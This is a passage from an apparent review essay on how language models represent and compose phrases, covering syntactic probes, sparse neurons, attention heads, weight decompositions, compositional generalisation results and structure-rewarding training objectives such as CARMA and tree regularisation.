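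At layer 16, the polar probe's angles separated pairs of relations of the same type from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe. The raw vectors reached 0.80 without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters. If so, part of the polar probe's success may also reflect word class. On the strictest measure, which requires the right link, type and direction, the polar probe got 70.2% of relations right in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

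Some of the errors may come from the probe's assumptions. In "big red balloon", both adjectives have the same relation to the noun. If both relations point the same way and have length one, "big" and "red" are at the same point, but the tree puts them two links apart. So no matrix can satisfy both of the probe's goals for such a phrase.

The probes show that a small subspace contains the tree, but not that the model uses it. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. They found that 85% of the studies with probes recovered syntactic information, with no substantial difference between grammatical phenomena. But the models' accuracy did differ between phenomena. For example, agreement was much easier than negation. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a structure. Only 19% of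 the studies intervened in a model to test what it uses.

Another geometric measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a vector within a set. Points on a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because distance along the wire is enough to locate each point, even though the wire bends through three dimensions. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found that the intrinsic dimension of a model's vectors reflects how compositional the dataset is, and that this relation develops during training as the model learns linguistic features. This is evidence that compositional structure shapes the vectors as a whole. It does not show where that structure is located, because vectors with a low intrinsic dimension can still spread over many directions, as the points on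 the wire do.

### Neurons that follow the rhythm of phrases

The most striking figures for sparsity come from a method first used in neuroscience. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) joined many four-syllable Chinese sentences into one text, each sentence made of two two-syllable phrases. They recorded each MLP neuron's activation at every syllable and treated the text as if it ran at four syllables per second, so sentences repeated once per second and phrases twice. They then looked for neurons whose activation had a strong rhythm at one of these rates that weakened when they shuffled the words within each sentence.

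Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of probe to Chinese versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in a conference poster, *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*. Only 1,337 units in Llama 2 (0.39%) and 1,681 in Llama 3 (0.37%) met their criteria. These units' activations also tracked how deeply a word was nested in the sentence, beyond what the length of the text could explain. Ablating them lowered accuracy on a reading-comprehension test towards chance, while ablating random units from the same layers did not significantly lower it. Ablation had similar effects in Qwen and DeepSeek models.

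The ablation result is good evidence that these units matter. The percentages are weaker evidence of how localised sentence structure is, because they depend on the cutoff. An and colleagues kept only neurons that scored at least two standard deviations above the average. In any network, this rule can select at most a fifth of the neurons for a given rhythm, and it selects about 2.3% if the scores follow a bell curve. With their criteria, the share of selected neurons peaked at 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. Showing that 0.39% of the units are enough would require ablating all the others and testing what the model can still do.

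It is also unclear what the rhythm measures. A neuron that responds only to the first syllable of each sentence has the activations 1, 0, 0, 0, repeated. This pattern contains the sentence rhythm and the phrase rhythm equally strongly, although the neuron never responds to a phrase boundary within the sentence. Word classes can also produce a rhythm, since a neuron that responds to verbs will fire once per sentence if the verb always comes third. Shuffling the words removes both this regularity and the phrases, so a comparison with shuffled words cannot show which of them produced the rhythm. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, describe the same problem in neuroscience, where models that build hierarchical structure and models that only associate items in a sequence both predict the rhythm.

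Reading comprehension is also a broad test. A model could fail it because it can no longer track phrases, or because the ablation has damaged something more basic, such as its ability to produce an answer. Yang and colleagues' finding about nesting depth makes a role in sentence structure more plausible, but a test on sentences that differ only in structure would be more convincing.

### Whether different constructions share units

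Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 English constructions, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". For every construction, they selected the 1% of units in the residual stream (individual numbers in the stream, not MLP neurons) whose activations grew or shrank most reliably between the two versions.

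When they split the pairs for a construction into halves and repeated the selection, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on the construction by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 constructions; the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Most constructions shared few units, and agreement was the main exception. Two constructions that test different types of agreement, such as "these cats" and "the cats sleep", shared about 15% to 23% of their units on average, while an agreement construction and one of another kind shared 6% to 8%. The models therefore seem to treat agreement as a category, but have no general-purpose syntax units.

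A control experiment makes this sharing of units look less specific to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. The units most responsive to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the overlap between types of agreement.

These units are axes of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary, so even the consistent selections and the ablation results are weaker evidence for localisation than they seem. Suppose a model registers a grammatical error along one direction, at a random angle to 3,072 axes. The axes that contribute most to this direction will be the same whichever half of the data is used. The top 1% of them will hold about 8% of the signal, so ablating them removes about eight times as much of it as ablating a random 1%. Both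 results could therefore appear even if no axis had a special role in grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may miss more distributed representations and structure that does not line up with the axes.

Number does seem to occupy a direction. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, calculated the difference between the average embeddings of singular and plural nouns in two models that accept both images and text. They then taught the models a pair of invented nouns, one singular and one plural, by changing only the embeddings of those two words. In one condition, the captions were identical and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several.

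The embedding of the new singular noun moved towards the singular end of the number direction, and that of the new plural noun towards the plural end. The models then chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with three other nouns between subject and verb, though less often than for real nouns. Agreement mechanisms that Studdiford and Misra had located beforehand also worked for the new nouns. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the new nouns could hardly have succeeded without these mechanisms, so it is more informative that pictures alone were enough to move the embeddings to the right place. A model that stored agreement separately for each noun would have had nothing to apply to the new ones, so the models' success is evidence of a shared, systematic code for at least one grammatical feature.

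### Attention heads and the attachment of phrases

Deciding what a phrase describes is closer to composition than agreement is, since agreement usually depends on one feature of the subject. In "The carpenter cuts the beam with a saw", the last phrase describes the cutting, but in "The carpenter cuts the beam with a notch", it describes the beam. Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 complete 100 such sentences. Each prompt first mentioned both options, for example by saying that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch. The model chose the instrument in 75% of cases, the attribute of the object in 4%, and some other word in 21%.

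To find out which components favoured the instrument, Arnold and Gröbner measured how far each attention head's contribution to the residual stream points towards one word and away from the other. Head 2 in the first layer stood out among the model's 208 heads. They multiplied its value vectors by numbers from −1 to −5. Where the effect was strongest, instruments fell to 33% of completions and attributes rose to 36%, while the remaining 31% used neither word.

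A single head can therefore strongly influence which word completes the phrase. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it, and a multiplier below −1 also amplifies the reversed contribution. The experiment shows that the head can push the model away from instruments, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the head to select the word.

The head may not be tracking attachment either. A first-layer head receives the tokens before any attention has mixed them, so its input contains no information that the saw belongs to the carpenter. It can only give more weight to some words or positions than to others. In the examples that Arnold and Gröbner print in the main text, the instrument always comes before the attribute, so a head that gave more weight to the earlier of the two nouns would produce the same pattern. Swapping the order of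 the two opening statements would test this explanation.

Heads could also track who did what to whom. According to *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), this information has little weight in models' sentence vectors as a whole. That is compatible with Dawlah and colleagues' finding that linear probes could read a person's role almost perfectly, because roles may take up only a few of a vector's directions. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* also looks for roles in individual heads by comparing the attention weights between content words in sentences that keep or reverse the roles. Attention weights do not show what information a head takes from a word, so showing that a head carries the role would require patching its output.

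Models may also process grammatical structure separately from word order. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) conclude in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* that models use separate components for grammars based on nested groups of words and for artificial grammars based on word positions. This is also a kind of localisation, since a component can specialise in hierarchical grammar even if many others also process it.

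### Pieces of weight matrices

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but training has no reason to give each one a single job. Researchers have therefore started to divide the weights themselves. The simplest way is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a sum of pieces:

Wx = Σ σₖ (vₖ · x) uₖ

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector x points along one direction, vₖ, scales that amount by σₖ, and writes the result along another direction, uₖ. One piece of a head might carry over information about size from the word "small" while another carries over whether a noun is plural. Ablating the whole head would remove both.

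Ahmad and colleagues found several functions within single heads this way. They multiplied each piece by a factor between 0 and 1, and trained these factors to reduce as many pieces as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. A small set of pieces was enough to reproduce GPT-2's behaviour on sentences like the one about Mary and John, on the choice between "he" and "she", and on comparisons of numbers. These tasks involve little phrase meaning, but the results show that a circuit can consist of small parts of heads and MLPs rather than whole ones.

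Singular value decomposition can only return read directions that are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of write directions. If a head reads size along (1, 0) and colour along (1, 1)/√2, the method cannot return both directions. Superposition makes such non-perpendicular directions likely.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, removed this restriction. Their method also divides each weight matrix into pieces that read along one direction and write along another, but the directions can overlap, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training pushes the pieces to meet three conditions:

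- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any given input.
- The model's output stays the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is ablated, fully or in part.

To enforce the last condition, the method searches for the combinations of ablations that do the most damage. This makes it harder for a piece to count as unneeded just because another piece cancels its effect.

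Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In its attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. This is possible because the heads' matrices sit side by side in one larger matrix. In a layer with two heads of two dimensions each, a piece that writes along (1, 0, 1, 0) reaches both heads. Someone who ablated either head would remove part of the effect and might conclude that two heads share the function, even though a single piece of the weights performs it. The same could be true of the name-order signal in GPT-2 Small, to which all the heads of layer 8 seemed to contribute.

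Some of the behaviours they decomposed involve simple structure, such as moving information from the previous syntactic boundary and closing brackets. They have not shown that the components combine word meanings, and the model is tiny by current standards. Even so, the result suggests that a function distributed over heads can still have a compact form.

### What the unselected parts are doing

Parts of a model that are not among the most responsive may still contribute. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiment, the models still got most of the sentence pairs right without the top 1% of units, so the other 99% must have held enough information to do so, whether they contribute in normal operation or serve as a backup.

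Small sets of neurons can also have large effects without carrying out most of the computation. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, got models to perform a task by changing as few as 0.01% of their neurons. These neurons were spread over several layers, and their effects were not simply proportional to the size of the change. The intervention can succeed because the neurons switch on a computation that many other parts of the model then carry out. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues developed a measure of how much of a network takes part in processing. They found that computation in language models is generally dense, and that its density changes as the model runs.

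As with layers, pooling results across many structures can hide how few parts each one needs. A network that used 1% of its pieces on each sentence, but a different 1% every time, would look fully distributed over a large collection of texts. No unit is shared by all 67 constructions, as one would expect if the network works partly in this way. "Small elephant" might need only a handful of weight pieces, and "alleged thief" might need a different handful.

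## Whether distributed composition explains failures on new combinations

If a model spreads its handling of phrases over many parts, that is a reason to redesign it only if the spreading leads to mistakes. Aljaafari and colleagues, who suggest special training objectives or changes to the architecture, do not lay out the full argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Composition in language models is distributed.
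2. Distributed composition is fragile.
3. This fragility causes errors on ordinary inputs.
4. A more local form of composition would remove those errors.

Whether composition is distributed depends on the kind of part. In Llama2-7B, a few attention heads in one layer do much of the joining of a split word, while GPT-OSS seems to spread a word's grammatical role over several token positions. Models with a more local form of composition are the best evidence on whether it would help. The two middle claims, about fragility and its effect on ordinary errors, remain to be examined.

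### Whether spreading a code makes it fragile

The classic view is that distributed codes are unusually robust because they degrade gracefully. Damage to a few units makes the whole code slightly less accurate instead of wiping out one item. McCoy and colleagues, who credit the idea to McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), suggest that graceful degradation could make a symbol system built from neurons more resistant to some kinds of noise than an ordinary program.

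Suppose that 100 neurons each have the value 1 if the subject is "cats" and −1 if it is "dogs", and a later layer adds them up. If we set ten neurons to zero at random, the total is 90 or −90, and its sign still identifies the subject. If only one of the 100 neurons carried the information, setting ten to zero at random would erase it 10% of the time.

The protection comes from redundancy, which a distributed code need not have. The four-number code for "cats chase dogs", with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), has very little. Setting the first 2 to zero distorts both words, but each is still closer to the right word than to the other, so neither is lost. Setting the second 2 to zero gives (1, 0) for both words, which is equally close to "cats" and "dogs", so both are lost. In a local code with one number for each pairing of word and role, setting either of the two active numbers to zero always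 loses one word. On average, the two codes do equally well.

Distribution over layers differs from distribution over neurons because layers work in sequence. If composing a phrase took ten steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and no later step could repair an earlier one, the result would be right only 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of the time. Aljaafari and colleagues' claim is mainly about layers, so graceful degradation among neurons does not refute it. But the assumption that later steps cannot repair earlier ones is doubtful for a transformer, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote unless something cancels it. A model that composed every phrase in a single layer would also depend completely on that layer.

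Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that ablating a random 1% of residual-stream units did little harm to grammatical performance, which is some evidence of robustness to random damage. Constituent pooling does far more harm, but it replaces every activation value at several token positions at once, and redundancy among neurons cannot protect against that.

### Whether experimental damage predicts errors on real text

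Even if a model is fragile under an intervention, that kind of disturbance may never occur in use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily interventions produce unnatural activations in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the activations a model produces for real inputs lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then possible. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching single numbers will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape other than a box lined up with the axes.

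Grant and colleagues also examined three common kinds of intervention in real models, including a version of DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on a set of benchmark prompts, so that researchers can check for such cases. A researcher who triggers one of these pathways changes the model's output but learns nothing about how the model handles those prompts.

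Pooling has the same weakness as evidence about ordinary errors. Aljaafari and colleagues also scored only prompts that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so their data contain no ordinary errors to explain. They report that pooling harms larger models more, yet larger models do better on the same tasks without it. If the reported difference is real, it is some evidence against fragility being a major cause of errors, although larger models may have other strengths that make up for their fragility.

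For a better test, researchers could rank phrases by how much damage pooling does, then check whether the same model makes more mistakes about the most fragile phrases in unaltered sentences. They would have to match the phrases for frequency, since a rare phrase could be both fragile and hard to understand. Aljaafari and colleagues did not run this test.

Dhar and colleagues compared internal vectors with errors, and their probes gave steadier results than the same models' answers. Much of the variation in errors must therefore come from something the probes do not detect, such as how a model interprets the prompt. But Dhar and colleagues did not measure fragility, so their results do not show whether fragility causes any of the errors.

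### Compositional codes without compositional generalisation

The best-known failures involve compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Two older benchmarks established the problem. SCAN (2018) tests whether a network can turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and COGS (2020) tests whether it can turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. In COGS, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Dhar and colleagues consider both benchmarks a poor fit for modern language models, whose training text probably already covers much of the same English.

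McCoy and colleagues' DISCOVER experiments suggest that networks bind words to roles systematically. If they do, it is puzzling that they fail on new combinations. The researchers propose that a network may form a compositional code only for the combinations it is trained on.

They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. In a well-known result, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came close to the vector for "queen". Suppose the first number in each vector stands for royalty and the second for gender, with man = (0, 1), woman = (0, −1) and king = (1, 1). The result is (1, −1), which would be the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, and nothing in its design requires related words to have related vectors. If "queen" never appeared in training, its vector would stay where it started, perhaps at (0.3, 0.8), even though all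 the other words would still form a compositional code.

On this account, the network fails on "hedgehog" as an object because training never shaped its response to that combination. A more local code would not help, because training would not have shaped the effect of a separate neuron for "hedgehog as object" either.

McCoy and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and they note that later researchers have questioned the result about "queen". Unlike a lookup table, a transformer also applies the same weights to every word, so it can carry over what it learned from "cat" as an object to "hedgehog", though how far it does so has to be tested.

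### A better solution inside a failing network

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) examines the internal computations of a small transformer that fails on new combinations. Kumon and Yanaka trained it from scratch because a pretrained model would already have seen the structures they wanted to withhold. One version translated English into Japanese, and another turned English into logical formulas.

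In the training sentences, prepositional phrases described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". One test used them to describe indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", and another used them to describe subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". Kumon and Yanaka then trained a mask that switched off some of the network's weights and left the others unchanged, to see whether part of the network could do better than the whole. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right.

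| Task and new position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Formulas, indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Translation, subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Formulas, subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

The network therefore contained a much better solution for indirect objects than the one it used, but other weights interfered with that solution. This result comes closest to supporting the claim that a more selective network would make fewer errors. But the subnetworks still kept roughly 50% to 71% of the weights in each layer. The mask was also trained on examples of the new structure, which may explain some of the gain. The low score in the last row suggests that a mask cannot produce a good solution from just any network.

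Kumon and Yanaka removed syntactic information from the activations at every layer to find out what the subnetworks relied on. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy to almost zero. Removing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced accuracy less, although a fully compositional solution should have needed that information. They conclude that the subnetwork for indirect objects combines syntax with some non-compositional shortcut. In translation, the network learned the shortcut early in training and the syntactic solution more gradually.

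Removing information about phrases that describe direct objects improved accuracy on subjects, especially for formulas. The network had apparently tied such phrases too closely to the direct object position, the only one where it had seen them. A localised code could also tie a structure too closely to its usual position.

Kumon and Yanaka argue that transformers need a stronger built-in tendency to use syntax, but different data also helped in one of their experiments. When they added sentences in which relative clauses described direct and indirect objects, accuracy on prepositional phrases with indirect objects improved by about 40% in both tasks, without any change to the architecture. The improvement seemed to depend on the relevant syntactic information.

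### Two-step recall and two ways to do it

A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies tasks of the form g(f(x)). For example, if x is the film *Cape Fear*, f gives its director, Martin Scorsese, and g gives the director's year of birth, 1942. The prompt contains ten worked examples and then only the film's title, so the model has to infer what to look up.

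The compositionality gap is how often a model fails a combined question when it gets each step right separately. The table shows the gap on four representative tasks.

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

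The gap shrinks as models get larger, but with diminishing gains, and Llama 3 did not improve from the 70-billion-parameter model to the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Writing down the director's name would split the hard question into two easy ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that exactly why o4-mini does better is unclear, because OpenAI has not published how the model works.

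They then looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get a ranking of words at that layer. The director's name scores 1 if it ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. For each case, they took the intermediate answer's highest score across all layers.

The model seemed to solve some tasks in two steps. When it had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" appeared on the way to "auténtico". For films, the model usually reached the year without any detectable trace of the director. The distinction was fairly sharp: 82% of cases scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The logit lens can miss information in another form, so a missing trace does not prove that the model skipped the step. However, a second decoding method and interventions on the activations gave similar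 results.

The geometry of the embeddings largely predicted which route the model took. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a mapping from the input embedding of x to the output vector of the final answer. The better this mapping worked, the more often the model went straight to the answer. Across tasks, the fit accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. The route was much less closely related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the model was often correct when it went straight to the answer.

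Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the two-step route to generalise better, but they did not test this. The expectation is reasonable, because a model that has learned f and g separately can use them in new combinations.

Their results also apply only loosely to phrases. In two-step recall, the second lookup cannot begin until the first has produced an answer, which is usually a word or name we can search for. In "small elephant", both parts are in the input, and the model doesn't need to find a third word before combining them. To go directly from a film to a year, the model must also have learned something about that pair, which is possible for an idiom but not for every adjective-noun pair.

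### Scale and coverage of combinations

Early work gave little reason to expect larger models to solve the problem. On SCAN, *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports that larger models tended to overfit and generalise worse, though less so when training included more of the basic commands. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more data kept improving results on a related task, but the task remained hard. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion parameters in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), they found that after fine-tuning, larger models did no better and sometimes did worse. Results did improve with model size when models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models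 still did better.

More recent work suggests that the variety of combinations in training matters most. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained MLPs without attention heads on artificial tasks that each combine a few modules from a fixed set, such as 3 out of 16, and tested them on combinations left out of training. The networks did better on these when they were trained on more tasks, and also when they were larger, if there was enough data. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

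Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can perform all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every combination would take exponentially more neurons. The proof shows that an efficient solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Training must also include every module, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If they did, several different rules could fit the training data equally well but give different results on new mixtures. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones noticeably reduced generalisation.

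When the networks generalised well, a linear probe could read from their activations which modules a task combined. Across different model sizes and ways of describing the task, the probe's success predicted generalisation closely, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.93. The relation also held in four image generators, with an R² between 0.49 and 0.76. The case for redesign lacks evidence of this kind, which measures a model's code and its errors together. A code can be linearly readable even if every neuron takes part in it. The evidence is only correlational, but it gives no reason to think that the failing networks needed a code with fewer neurons.

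Making a model larger may not be enough for it to handle new combinations. *COGITAO* (2025) found no noticeable gain on visual puzzles when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. The training set stayed at 100,000 examples, so this is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks help when there is enough data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, concluded that the diversity of the data matters more than the amount. Training on more combinations moved their vision models towards representing each combination as the sum of its concepts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of images, showing more combinations worked better than showing each one more often. For language models, *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via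 Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) reports gains from generating training instructions that combine skills in informative ways.

The strongest evidence that training can determine whether a model succeeds on new combinations comes from Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters and tested them on new sequences. Some models learned only from the final output, and others also learned from every intermediate result. When each function replaced letters according to its own random table, the models trained only on final outputs got 0% of new sequences right, even with just two functions, while those also trained on intermediate results got nearly all of them right.

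With more varied functions, models trained on final outputs often appeared to generalise, but mostly because some new sequences of functions gave the same results as sequences seen in training. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking the letter first. Accuracy was 70% when training included an equivalent for every test sequence and 4% when it included none.

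The models that scored 0% and those that were nearly perfect had the same architecture, so distributed composition in a transformer cannot by itself explain the failure. A defender of redesign could reasonably argue that writing out intermediate results makes composition more local, because each result gets its own tokens, but this supports changing the training data more than the architecture. Intermediate results also did not solve everything, since both kinds of model did worse the more the test sequences put functions in positions that were rare for them in training.

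Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only minimally otherwise. They could not control every difference between real programs, so they do not claim that doing the same job is the only cause of the improvement.

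None of these experiments measures how often today's best models fail on new combinations. Llama3-8B is small by current standards, and the newest models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from the first half of 2025. The gap has probably narrowed since then, given how much size and written reasoning helped. It is also hard to find a combination that is new to a current model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data.

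Architecture could still affect how much data a model needs. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, transformers generalised from fewer training tasks than MLPs did. A model with more built-in structure might therefore be worth having even if distributed composition causes no errors, provided it learns to handle new combinations from fewer examples.

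## Training objectives that reward constituent structure

Researchers can try to give a transformer more structure by changing what training rewards, without changing the architecture. Most such methods add a term to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A more drastic method forces most of the model's weights to zero.

### What next-word prediction asks of intermediate vectors

The usual loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token that comes next. If the next token after "a small" is "elephant" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

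Intermediate vectors affect this loss only through the model's predictions, so it doesn't favour a particular layer for combining "small" with "elephant".

An added term can favour one. Training then reduces

L = L(next word) + α L(structure),

where the second term depends on intermediate vectors and α sets its weight. Among networks that predict about equally well, training now prefers those with the rewarded structure. If α is large, it may also accept worse predictions.

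Earlier researchers used parse trees to reward constituent structure. Qian, Naseem and colleagues, in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, added a loss for predicting a sentence's parse. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki, in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, built parse trees into the attention weights during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a term that can either reward or penalise attention between grammatically linked words, depending on its sign. Suppressing a structure as well as promoting it helps researchers test whether behaviour depends on it.

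### What ordinary fine-tuning does to pooling damage

Ordinary fine-tuning is the natural comparison for a new objective because it usually reduced the performance drop from pooling in Aljaafari and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many percentage points their models lost on definitions with mean pooling of words, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | 1% depth, before | 1% depth, after | 75% depth, before | 75% depth, after |
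|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 9.15 | 10.01 | 2.62 | 1.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.51 | 22.70 | 31.03 | 14.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.27 | 6.71 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Llama3-8B | 24.99 | 23.42 | 3.40 | 3.47 |

Across four depths and four ways of merging, the damage fell in 54 of 64 comparisons. Seven of the ten exceptions were in GPT-2 large, and six of those seven were in the first quarter of the network. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that this model may have overfitted.

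The fine-tuning loss contained nothing about constituents, so a simpler explanation for the improvement is that the models became more confident. Suppose pooling lowers the right answer's score by 2 relative to the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the right answer led by 1 before fine-tuning and by 3 afterwards, pooling will make the original model answer wrongly but not the fine-tuned one. A smaller drop in accuracy under pooling is therefore weak evidence that a model composes words differently.

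### CARMA

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *CARMA*, fine-tuned models with two extra terms meant to keep related tokens together and make their vectors change smoothly between layers. The full loss is

L = (1 − λ) L(task) + λ (γ L(MI) + η L(stability)),

where λ, γ and η are weights. The best values of λ were between 0.2 and 0.5, so the extra terms had a substantial share of the total.

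The first term is based on a standard method for estimating mutual information. For each token, let A be the sum of the exponentials of its vector's similarities to the vectors of related tokens, and let B be the same sum for unrelated tokens. The term is then −log(A/(A + B)), which falls as the vectors of related tokens become more similar and those of unrelated tokens less similar. The paper describes the related tokens only as semantically or syntactically related, so it is unclear how closely they match constituents.

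The second term penalises changes between one layer's output v and the next layer's output v′:

|v′ − v|² / (|v|² + |v′|²)

Suppose a layer adds information about "small" to the vector at "elephant", changing it from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The penalty is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If the layer adds nothing, the penalty is zero. This term therefore discourages the selected layers from composing, unless doing so helps enough with the task or the first term to outweigh the penalty.

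Aljaafari and colleagues applied the terms about a third of the way through seven models with up to about 3 billion parameters. One task was to supply a word given its definition (9,563 training examples), and the other was to classify the sentiment of film reviews (8,544).

With words pooled at the earliest layers, the reported gains on definitions ranged from about 1% for Llama-3B and Qwen-3B to 16.89% for Gemma-2B. But the training objective's first term makes related vectors more alike, so averaging them changes them less. If the related tokens include pieces of the same word, training could reduce the damage from pooling without improving composition.

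The synonym test is less closely related to the training objective. Aljaafari and colleagues replaced 25% or 40% of the words in each prompt with synonyms and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. On definitions, CARMA preserved more answers than ordinary fine-tuning in 7 of 14 comparisons, and the difference was never more than 2.62 points. On sentiment, it did better in 4, worse in 9 and the same in 1, according to the full tables in the appendix. The paper's main table gives different figures for Gemma-2B on sentiment, in which CARMA does worse than ordinary fine-tuning instead of better.

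Aljaafari and colleagues emphasise that CARMA makes results more stable, but on definitions, results varied less between runs than with ordinary fine-tuning in only 8 of 14 comparisons. Accuracy on unaltered definitions improved by 5% for Llama-3B and 1.7% for GPT-2 large. Training took between 1.3 and 7.6 times as long, but CARMA adds no overhead when running the finished model.

These results don't show that CARMA moved composition to different layers. The paper also doesn't report what each term does alone, so we can't tell whether keeping related tokens together caused the gains in accuracy.

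### Tree regularisation

*Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) takes the output of a few attention heads at one layer and rescales it to length one at each token. The vector at a span's last token represents the span. The loss rewards vectors that make a constituent easy to separate from its context.

Let d(x, y) be the length of what remains of x after removing the part that lies along y. For vectors of length one, d is 1 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they lie on the same line. The independence of a span from token i to token j is

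S(i, j) = d(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁) + d(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ),

where h is the vector at each token. The first part compares the span with what comes before it, and the second compares it with the next token. At the beginning or end of the text, the missing part counts as zero.

Take the phrase "very small elephant" on its own. The right way to split it is "very small" and "elephant", because "very" modifies "small". The wrong split is "very" and "small elephant". Each split's score is the sum of S for its two parts:

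- Right split: d(elephant, small) + d(elephant, small)
- Wrong split: d(small, very) + d(elephant, very)

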